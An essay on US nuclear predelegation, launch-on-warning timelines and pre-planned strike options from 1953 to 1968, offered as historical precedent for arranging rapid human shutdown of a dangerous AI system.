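# Nuclear pre-delegation and launch on warning as precedents for AI emergencies

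## How many minutes a missile warning leaves

Nuclear predelegation means giving military commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Both practices developed during the Cold War, when American and Soviet missiles could reach the other country in about half an hour, and sometimes much less. A government that waited for an alarm to start deliberating might not finish in time, so governments made parts of the decision in peacetime. They also reduced their war plans to short lists of prepared options.

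People often explain pre-delegation and launch on warning by the short warning time, but planners also worried about severed communications, missiles in fixed and known silos, and the difficulty of coordinating a very large force. It matters which of these worries led to the policies, because people might one day have only minutes to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the nuclear arrangements are an obvious thing to copy.

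### The machinery

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents may ask for advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), their military advisers must transmit and carry out the order once it is given. The people, procedures and equipment that connect the president to the weapons are called nuclear command and control. Harvey (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four jobs for the system: detect and identify an attack, convene the president and senior advisers, send an authenticated order to the forces, and keep control of the surviving forces.

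Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the warning system to their fellow senators in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars later track the missile. Computers and communication links carry the results to command posts. There were four at the time: the Pentagon's, its alternate in Maryland, the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. The network has since grown, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Software now sorts the sensor data, lays out options and composes the launch message, but a person still has to decide whether to launch.

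### Thirty minutes

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the missile fields of the central United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) divides that half-hour into steps. The minutes are Bruce Blair's own estimates, and he had been a missile launch officer. In the table, STRATCOM is US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

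| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot plume |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
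| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
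| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

The last American missile leaves in the same minute that the first Russian warhead may land, so the timeline has no slack. The president's briefing lasts about sixty seconds, and any other advisers who joined the call in time only listen unless the president asks for their views.

Waiting for radar confirmation uses up much of the warning time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, explains that the United States does not assess a warning as a viable threat until two independent sources that rely on different physics agree, typically a satellite and a radar. This rule is the best protection against a false alarm, but it takes up a third to a half of the flight because the satellite reports at minute one and the radar at minute ten or later. *MX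 Missile Basing* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981), a study of where the United States might put a new missile, makes the general point that the more complete a sensor's information is, the later it comes. By minute fifteen the warning system could predict where the warheads would fall, but only five to ten minutes would then remain for deciding.

Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair's table allows about seven minutes after the briefing, though two years earlier The Japan Times (2017) had reported his figure as ten at most. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three minutes at best. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a range from twenty minutes down to none. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, has published a maximum of eighteen to twenty-eight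 minutes. Its figure is higher because it subtracts only the launch process, which takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, so detection, assessment and briefing must all fit into the remaining time. Much of the disagreement comes from how much time each source sets aside for other steps. Blair reserves about ten minutes between the president's choice and the last missile's departure, while the Office of Technology Assessment thought a few minutes would be enough.

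(Lewis and the Office of Technology Assessment both write "launch under attack" for firing before the incoming warheads land. That is launch on warning as defined above. In a stricter sense, launch under attack means firing only after someone has confirmed a detonation.)

No one has timed a president's decision after a real missile warning, so every figure for that step is an estimate. Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers had called each grade of emergency conference. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences" to look at signals that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four times they went up to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest grade, the "missile attack conference",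 brings in the president, and as of October 1980 no one had ever convened it. Chambers and colleagues (2019) found that officers had correctly identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision about using weapons. The closest evidence on the president's step comes from drills. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, says that after watching many exercises he thinks it highly likely that a president would be uncertain in the minutes available to decide.

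A more basic objection to the clock is that it measures the wrong thing. The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the moment after which a response no longer works, so its length depends on the response. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off. Only the silo missiles can neither hide nor move, so only they face a deadline at minute thirty. A president who doubts the warning can ride out the attack, which means absorbing it and retaliating with what survives. Chambers and colleagues therefore reject the idea that an alarm leads automatically to a launch, and say the pressure to fire early would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. Blair's own sequence supports them on one point. It continues past the end of the table, and American submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, when Russian warheads are already landing.

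This is a strong objection as far as the weapons go. It assumes that somebody is still alive and connected to give the order.

### Ten minutes, or five

A missile from a submarine near the American coast has a shorter flight, which the Office of Technology Assessment put at five to ten minutes to coastal targets such as Washington and eight to fifteen to the central United States. In 1981 it assumed that such missiles were too few and too inaccurate to be the main threat to silos, but they could destroy command bunkers, communication nodes and the capital. In Blair's table, STRATCOM's commander begins the briefing at minute nine, by which time such a missile may already have killed the president.

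A decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders who can order retaliation or cuts their communications. Hart and Goldwater did not expect the first salvo to destroy the whole command system, but they thought the country would then depend on whatever had got into the air in time. The law names a successor to a dead president, but Winnefeld says it would be very difficult to get a usable order from that successor within the half-hour.

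The Office of Technology Assessment described a hypothetical Soviet attack to illustrate the hardware, cautioning that it was not claiming the scenario was plausible. Soviet ICBMs and submarine missiles are launched at the same time. At minute five, sensors show that Washington is a target, with impact expected at minute ten. In one version, the capital is hit, the flying command post loses contact with the president, no procedure establishes a successor in time, and the American ICBMs stay in their silos. In the other version, officers have the president on the line at minute five. The president authorizes a launch if Washington is destroyed and picks an option, which the crew of the flying command post cannot read. The connection is then lost, and at minute twelve detectors confirm nuclear explosions on Washington. At minute fifteen, with the probes and aircraft still showing an attack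 on the silos, the crew carries out the order.

Both versions have the same flight times and weapons, but the outcomes differ because in the second the government had arranged in peacetime for full two-way communication with the president at that moment. So warning time alone does not determine what happens. An attack that leaves thirty minutes endangers missiles, while one that leaves ten endangers the person who decides, and a remedy for one danger may do nothing about the other.

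### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the right person properly orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem, because measures that serve one requirement can undermine the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) gives the example of predelegation. Spreading authority and capability to lower ranks may spoil an enemy's plan for a first strike, but it also raises the risk that someone fires without authorization or in the confusion of battle. A permissive action link has the opposite effect. It keeps a weapon inert until someone supplies proper authorization, which stops a thief but would also stop a loyal commander whose superiors had died before sending the code. *When the World's at Stake*, published by War on the Rocks, describes another common safeguard, which requires two or more people at various points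 in the chain to agree.

The military can test and quantify the "always" half. A June 2020 STRATCOM instruction, the subject of the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), defines one measure as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit the weapon. The "never" half is harder to quantify. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that electronic faults tend to be random and are unlikely to imitate a plausible attack on several different sensors at once. But people make structured mistakes, such as loading a simulated attack into a live computer, and the office saw no way to set and enforce a limit on the probability of such mistakes.

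The definition also leaves out one kind of disaster. If the president believes a false alarm and gives a valid order, the codes will match and the locks will open as they should. The country will have started a nuclear war by mistake without anyone breaking the "never" rule.

Winnefeld sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. If there is no attack and no launch, the result is a close call. A launch in response to a real attack is what the system exists to threaten. He wants to prevent the other two outcomes: a real attack that goes unanswered because the president was unsure, and an irrevocable launch when there is no attack. More time would help with both, whereas locks on weapons would not, so the minutes matter even if every officer in the chain of command can be trusted.

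### Who, when and what

Governments short of time can settle parts of the decision beforehand. Predelegation settles *who* may decide, as in the instructions President Eisenhower issued in the 1950s. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes it as authorizing military action in advance without knowing exactly when and how commanders will use the authority. Launch on warning settles *when* to act, which is when sensors report an attack. Warning satellites later made this posture more practical. Pre-planned strike options settle *what* to do. Each option is a set of targets and weapons that staff work out in peacetime and a leader can order as a unit. From 1960, the American options were in a single war plan, the SIOP.

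In the earlier example, Washington is lost at minute ten. If the president had only given a general in the flying command post authority to act, the general could fire at once or wait until evening, and would have to choose the targets. If the president had only decided to fire on warning, and had kept all the authority, nobody could give the order and nobody would have chosen targets. If there were only a binder of strike options, it would go unused until a lawful successor was found.

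The Office of Technology Assessment expected that extensive improvised retargeting would be hard to manage in the time a missile warning leaves, so a country that plans to launch on warning needs to prepare at least some of its options in advance. However, a prepared option may not suit the attack that comes.

One arrangement on its list is harder to classify. The president would decide in advance which response to use for each pattern of warning data, and the crews of the flying command posts would carry it out unless the president vetoed or changed it. The Office of Technology Assessment was not sure whether this counted as delegation, since encryption could keep the crews from knowing what they were about to execute. The arrangement certainly changes what happens if nobody decides before the window closes. Under ordinary presidential control the missiles would stay in their silos, but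 under this arrangement the crews would launch them.

A company or government facing an AI emergency would also have to decide who may order a shutdown, what evidence is enough, and exactly what the operators switch off. A prepared response is an action for which someone has made all three decisions before the emergency. If people must stop a dangerous system within minutes, which of these decisions should they make beforehand, and what risks would that create?

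## Advance authority for commanders, 1953–1968

In July 1948 President Harry Truman refused to hand US atomic bombs to the armed services and left them with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) credits him with establishing presidential control over the use of the weapons. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, kept that principle but also signed a series of papers that allowed some generals and admirals to use nuclear weapons without asking him. Many of the documents below are public because the National Security Archive, the Washington research institute where William Burr is an analyst, spent years appealing for their declassification.

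Officials in the 1950s distinguished between holding nuclear weapons and having permission to use them. In March 1956 the Department of Defense complained to Eisenhower about the procedure for transferring weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military in an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 had shown that serious delays were possible even without an attack disrupting the officials involved. The department wanted faster transfers but added that a transfer did not imply any authority to use the weapons.

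### Air defence came first

In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defences. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time often missed, but a nuclear explosion could destroy a bomber from some distance. The panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It thought officers would have little or no chance of getting permission in the hectic period after they detected a raid, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents research by the historian Christopher Bright. The panel expected little harm to people below, since the warheads were small and would explode high up. Eisenhower signed the authorization in April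 1956.

A shortage of time explains this authorization better than it explains any of the later ones, though the deadline came from the defenders' weapons. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive, and a 1957 headline in U.S. News and World Report put the warning time the country was paying for at two hours. A president could perhaps have approved the whole defence at once in that time. But the panel wanted pilots and missile crews to engage the bombers as soon as the warning system identified them, while they were still far from their targets, so every minute spent asking for approval would have let the bombers come closer.

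The arrangement did not stay secret for long. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told the same magazine that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He added that his officers would probably be on the phone when the weapon went off. Few members of the public objected, although Bright calculates that air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal by 1961.

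### The 1957 authorization and the 1959 instructions

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" was the official word for use). In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, later explained that the 1956 paper had covered attack from the air, and that the 1957 one added attack from the sea, assaults on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A week before Eisenhower's approval, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force, in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president.

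The authorization had no effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. That took until late 1959, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a White House meeting in June 1958 at which the president objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for a rapid response might require more delegation. Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown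 them to nobody else.

Reviewing the draft in September 1958, Lay found several places where a careful officer could make a mistake. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat", yet it gave as an example one submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. It let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country if fighting broke out in that region. The draft also allowed a commander defending against an attack to hit the attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay pointed out that, with long-range weapons, this kind of defence might amount to retaliation.

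By the end of 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had versions of the instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command, the Atlantic Command and the European Command. The National Security Archive (2001) adds that the secretary of defense could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to John F. Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, wrote the clearest description of the triggers in a one-page memorandum to Johnson, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). It groups the updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's, under four emergencies.

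| Emergency | When a commander could act alone | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | If the delay in asking would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | If the delay in asking would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
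| Nuclear attack on the United States | After every effort to reach the president | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | After every effort to reach the president "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Eisenhower believed that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military units, and Bundy thought this explained the greater latitude in the first two cases. The fourth case included non-nuclear assaults on American forces, so if the Warsaw Pact had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Burr notes that this fitted NATO planning at the time, which relied on early nuclear use in a major war in central Europe.

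The commanders' authority had several limits. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a February 1957 version of the instructions that restricted commanders to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets. It excluded minor attacks and required commanders to report to the president immediately afterwards. Under the final instructions, the authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Commanders also had to respect any agreement with the country whose territory they were using. The Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, a safeguard that is impossible with a ballistic missile in flight.

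Much of the text is still secret. The State Department's historians have printed the European version as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, with pages 3 to 6 missing and most of the procedures blacked out. When a government panel released part of the master instructions in 2001, it withheld some passages, apparently because the Pentagon's representative argued that they related to war plans still in effect. The government has not said whether or when predelegation ended. Blair's research indicates that it lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times, for *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, that some elements still existed.

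### Short of time, or out of contact?

The Joint Chiefs gave Strategic Air Command two reasons for advance authority. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the Office of the Historian, they tell the commander that he may act when "the urgency of time and circumstances" does not permit a decision by the president. They also call the authorization an emergency measure, necessary because an attack might disrupt communications.

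Bundy's four emergencies help to separate two reasons for advance authority: lack of time and loss of communications. In the first two emergencies, a commander could fire without calling even if his telephone worked, so the reason must have been lack of time. For retaliation, the Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would know about as much as the Pentagon did after a nuclear attack and would therefore give the order himself. They made an exception only where "immediate communications have become impossible". The head of Strategic Air Command could not retaliate merely because the president was taking too long. An assault on forces overseas falls in between, since an officer could stop trying to get through if his headquarters was about to be overrun.

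The dates also count against the idea that the short warning time of a missile attack led to predelegation. In May 1957 Eisenhower approved the authority to retaliate, and the Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully that August. Planners no doubt expected such missiles, but a bomber that reached Washington could also kill a president, even after hours of warning.

Commanders were given defensive authority because time would be short, and most of their authority to retaliate because communications might be lost. The authority to retaliate was the part that could have led to tens of millions of deaths. The missing pages may contain other reasons, but the Joint Chiefs explained the retaliatory part clearly enough in the material the government has released.

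Predelegation and launch on warning were separate policies. During the drafting, Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred on the continental United States. By 1964, according to the National Security Archive (2018), the instructions required confirmation that nuclear weapons had detonated on American territory. A general following them would have been launching under attack in the strict sense, or riding the attack out and retaliating later. The instructions settled who could order retaliation if the president could not, but they did not permit anyone to retaliate on radar warning alone.

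The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains a passage that fits badly with Eisenhower's demand for certainty. It requires the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and use them all to find out whether an attack has happened. He may "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications are impossible. The surrounding lines are secret and may have demanded further proof. If they did not, a communications failure alone could have led him to assume an attack that had not happened.

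### Eisenhower's case

Eisenhower worried a great deal about the wording of the instructions, but he gave commanders advance authority mainly because an enemy might otherwise hope to prevent retaliation by killing him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), the instructions were meant to allow a rapid reply if a Soviet attack on Washington killed the president and the other national leaders. The Office of Technology Assessment later illustrated the problem he was trying to prevent with a scenario in which the missiles stay in their silos because the flying command post has lost the president.

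However, a promise of retaliation deters only an enemy who believes it, and Eisenhower hid this one even from most of his own officers. The public first saw documents on the wider instructions in 1998. Soviet planners may have guessed that something of the kind existed, and Partridge's interview would have helped them do so. If they did not, the secrecy that protected Eisenhower from his allies' objections also weakened the deterrence.

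Eisenhower's second reason is more convincing. If the president had died without leaving written instructions, the surviving generals would still have had bombers, missiles and a reason to use them, and they would have had to invent the rules during a nuclear war. Written instructions specified which attacks they could respond to, which targets they could hit, and when their authority lapsed. In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to make sure that the language did not risk "giving license" to commanders. He asked to approve any further guidance himself, and he wanted Gates to meet the commanders in person so that everyone agreed on the letter and the spirit of the orders. He trusted the commanders to follow them. In Burr's reading, he also thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, so he did not expect the instructions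 to be needed.

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations. It was part of the emergency satchel now called the football.

### Bundy's warning and Admiral Felt

Eleven days later Bundy warned the new president in writing that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". He was concerned about how much Eisenhower had settled through what he called decisions in advance.

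The wording of Bundy's memorandum of 30 January 1961 is not in doubt, because the State Department has published it in its official series of diplomatic documents. The memorandum shows that the president's own adviser thought the danger was real ten days into the administration, but it does not show that any commander had come close to acting.

Bundy's fear also went beyond what the rules he later summarized literally allowed. An officer overseas who lost contact during a Soviet assault could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking him, but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union. In an undated commentary, the National Security Archive argues that presidents drew this line to keep a clash in Europe from setting off a general war. It also notes that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have cooperated in keeping a nuclear war confined to Europe.

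Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a consultant around 1960. By his account, Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces there from Hawaii, lost radio contact with Washington for part of an ordinary day because of atmospheric conditions. Felt had the same trouble reaching his own subordinates, so he passed his emergency authority down to some of them, Ellsberg said, in case they were cut off from him. At a 1977 press conference, reported in NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg claimed that some field commanders down to the rank of major had presidential authority to order a nuclear attack.

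If Ellsberg was right about Felt, a precaution against a rare disaster had become a regular source of danger. Eisenhower wanted commanders to have authority when an attack had cut them off, but in the Pacific, disturbances in the upper atmosphere could do the same in peacetime. Losing contact would therefore have been weak evidence that Washington had been destroyed, and a local clash during an outage could have met several of the conditions at once.

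The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for Bundy's memorandum. It rests mainly on what Ellsberg remembered officers telling him, and no order by Felt is among the declassified instructions described here. Ellsberg also said he briefed Bundy on the subject early in the Kennedy administration, so Bundy's alarm may not independently support Ellsberg's account.

The official papers make part of it plausible. Lay quoted the 1957 authorization as allowing delegation, where necessary, down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, in the western Pacific, was one of those commanders. But Eisenhower said in December 1958 that no commander should pass the authority down to that level without specific presidential approval, and gave the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe as an example. If Felt had no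 such approval, he broke the president's rule but stayed within the limit the president had signed. Some arrangement for succession was official by late 1968, when the Pacific commander's instructions spelled out how his personal authority would pass to someone else if he became unavailable.

Nothing in these papers supports the claim about majors. Even without authority, however, a major in charge of an isolated airfield could have had loaded aircraft and pilots who would obey him. Some of the officers Ellsberg interviewed may well have described this practical power as permission.

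### Locks

Kennedy changed the weapons but left Eisenhower's instructions in force. The surviving documents do not record why he kept the instructions, though cancelling them would have reopened the gap that Eisenhower had worried about while Kennedy was heading into a confrontation over Berlin.

According to the list in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, Kennedy issued a memorandum in June 1962 on permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier, for nuclear weapons in NATO. The project received the highest national priority in March 1963, and by August officials were writing about a similar link for Minuteman, the new silo-based missile.

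A commander's instructions can allow him to fire a nuclear weapon, but if the weapon is locked, he also needs the codes. If he keeps them in his safe, he can act on his advance authority. If they are in Washington, his authority is worthless in the one emergency for which the president gave it. Whoever decides where to keep the codes is therefore in effect deciding how much predelegation there is, whatever the instructions say.

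This is a concrete case of the always/never problem, and the military sometimes chose to do without a lock. Throughout the Cold War, American missile submarines had no lock that required a code from outside. Their crews relied instead on procedures that required several people to act together. Blair later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman missiles' unlock codes to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this, and the claim remains disputed, but what it describes is possible because the people who must operate a safeguard can usually find a way to make it ineffective.

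### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis came four months after Kennedy's memorandum on locks, when few if any weapons had them. It began when American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on the island, and for thirteen days American and Soviet forces were close together under great strain.

On the American side, the president and his advisers no longer wanted air defence commanders to use their standing authority to fire nuclear weapons. On 24 October General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, ordered a battalion of Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles to move from Texas to Florida, where the rules of engagement permitted only conventional explosives. Gerhart asked the Joint Chiefs whether those rules overrode his advance authority to use nuclear warheads against a raid from Cuba. He also pointed out that his Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads in most places.

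The Joint Chiefs answered that the defence of Florida was to be non-nuclear unless a pattern of attacks elsewhere indicated a wider war. The next day an Army general in their war room asked whether Gerhart could be right about the warheads. Gerhart was mostly right. Thirty-four sites around the country had two conventional warheads each. The battalion bound for Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so it could carry out a non-nuclear defence. At most other sites, a crew told by cable in the middle of the crisis to hold back its nuclear weapons would have had almost nothing else to fire, because planners had assumed years earlier that nuclear warheads would be the normal choice and had bought equipment accordingly.

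The Soviet side is harder to reconstruct. General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. They had roughly a hundred warheads for short-range rockets, coastal cruise missiles and light bombers, as well as those for the larger missiles that could reach American cities. American planners preparing an invasion did not know that the short-range warheads were there.

In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, told a conference in Havana that Pliyev initially had authority to use the short-range weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. Gribkov said the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given Pliyev this authority orally in the summer of 1962. A written draft from September would have let Pliyev decide for himself whether to use the weapons if American troops landed and he could not reach the defence ministry. The Joint Chiefs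 had set a similar condition for retaliation. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed the draft.

Historians still disagree about whether Moscow gave Pliyev advance authority to use short-range nuclear weapons. Mark Kramer argued that an unsigned draft is evidence that Moscow considered delegating and decided against it. Gribkov's defenders answer that Khrushchev's spoken approval would have been enough. The later orders are better documented. On 22 October, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October, he categorically confirmed that Pliyev could not use the short-range nuclear weapons without approval from Moscow. This second order may have withdrawn Pliyev's authority, as people often say, but it is equally consistent with Moscow repeating a rule that had always applied, to a general who might be about to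 face an invasion.

The dispute matters less for the last days of the crisis than for the first, because by 22 October Pliyev had no permission to use the weapons, whatever Khrushchev had told him in July. He still had the warheads, the launchers and the men who could put them together, and as far as historians have established, the weapons had no lock that only Moscow could open. If American troops had landed and bombing had cut his link to Moscow, his obedience to a telegram would have been the main thing preventing a nuclear strike on the troops.

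The Soviet submarine B-59 came closer to that position. It was one of four diesel submarines the Soviet navy had sent towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo alongside its conventional ones. On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but Soviet submarine officers later said they never received it. The crew had been under water for a long time in great heat, with failing batteries and no contact with Moscow.

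Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. After talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be sailing with him, Savitsky calmed down and surfaced.

The evidence for Orlov's story consists of recollections from long after the event. It supports a more modest account than the popular version, in which three officers vote and Arkhipov alone refuses. Some fellow officers doubted that Savitsky seriously meant to fire, and accounts differ on whether the worst moment came while the boat was submerged or after it surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it. It is also unclear whether the officers needed Moscow's permission to use the torpedo. The formal orders reserved that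 decision for Moscow, but some officers remembered an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if an attack holed the hull.

Savitsky probably did not have predelegated authority, so B-59 is poor evidence about the effects of formal predelegation and better evidence about what happens without it. A crew that is out of contact, apparently under attack, and able to fire is in much the same position as a predelegated commander, except that it lacks permission. That gives the crew a reason to hesitate, and on B-59 it may have been an important one. But withholding permission does not restore contact with the capital or physically prevent the crew from firing. Eisenhower could have cited the case in favour of written rules, and Bundy as an example of the lonely officer he had warned about.

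### Johnson's revisions

The crisis may have changed the mind of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. At the height of the crisis, the Air Force had gone ahead with a test launch of a long-range missile. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest". A commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and McNamara thought only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack.

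Fourteen months later, McNamara recommended that Johnson renew the instructions. The released documents do not show how he reconciled the two positions. Johnson approved the updated version, code-named Furtherance, on 26 March 1964. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes handwritten notes from a briefing Johnson received earlier that month. According to the notes, commanders who could not reach the president were to try the vice president, and if there was no vice president, McNamara had the power. The country had no vice president at the time because Johnson had succeeded Kennedy. The Speaker of the House was next in line by law, but the notes leave him out.

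Johnson never told the public that commanders had advance authority over nuclear weapons. When his opponent, Barry Goldwater, talked about it during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that it existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, and wrote his summary the next day.

The 1964 instructions had a serious defect because they gave commanders no option to leave China out of a retaliatory strike. If a nuclear attack had knocked out the president and every successor, the commanders were to retaliate against the "Sino-Soviet" bloc. Goodpaster, by then at the Joint Staff, clarified that March that this meant every communist country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia. But China and the Soviet Union had fallen out by 1964, and the main war plan already let a president strike the Soviet Union without striking China. Bundy's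 summary for Johnson described the retaliation as an attack on the Soviet Union and did not mention China.

The defect lasted until the autumn of 1968. On 14 October, in a break from discussions about Vietnam, Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, proposed changes to Johnson. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record three of them:

- The response could go to either the Soviet Union or China instead of automatically to both, and it could be limited, because an attack might be small or accidental.
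- The response to a conventional attack would be conventional, where the existing plan had called for a nuclear one.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. The second, Burr explains, was a guide to American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

"This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs agreed with the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day. (The State Department's own edition of the same notes, the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), prints Rostow's remark but leaves out the three changes he was talking about.)

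The first change addressed a worry about accidents that McNamara had raised nearly six years earlier. Under the earlier orders, a single stray warhead that destroyed Washington could have led to a full attack on two countries, at least one of which had played no part in the strike. Burr suggests that by 1968 the Soviet Union could do so much damage in reply that Johnson's advisers saw the value of a smaller response. He finds it unclear why nobody had made the change under McNamara, who had argued for years for more flexible war plans.

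The meeting notes do not define a limited response, and a commander would have had trouble finding one in the existing war plan. In 1969 the plan's smallest attack option would have used about 1,750 nuclear weapons.

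## Pre-planned strike options, 1960–1981

A commander looking for a limited response in 1968 would have turned to a war plan that dated from 1960. The officers who wrote it intended their forces to carry it out as a whole, and over the next twenty years several presidents tried to get smaller options from it.

### Eight months of work

By the late 1950s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across so many commands that several were planning to strike the same targets. Conferences between the commanders failed to resolve the overlap. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a single plan and a single target list. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) quotes him as wanting operations "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", relying as little as possible on communications once the war had begun.

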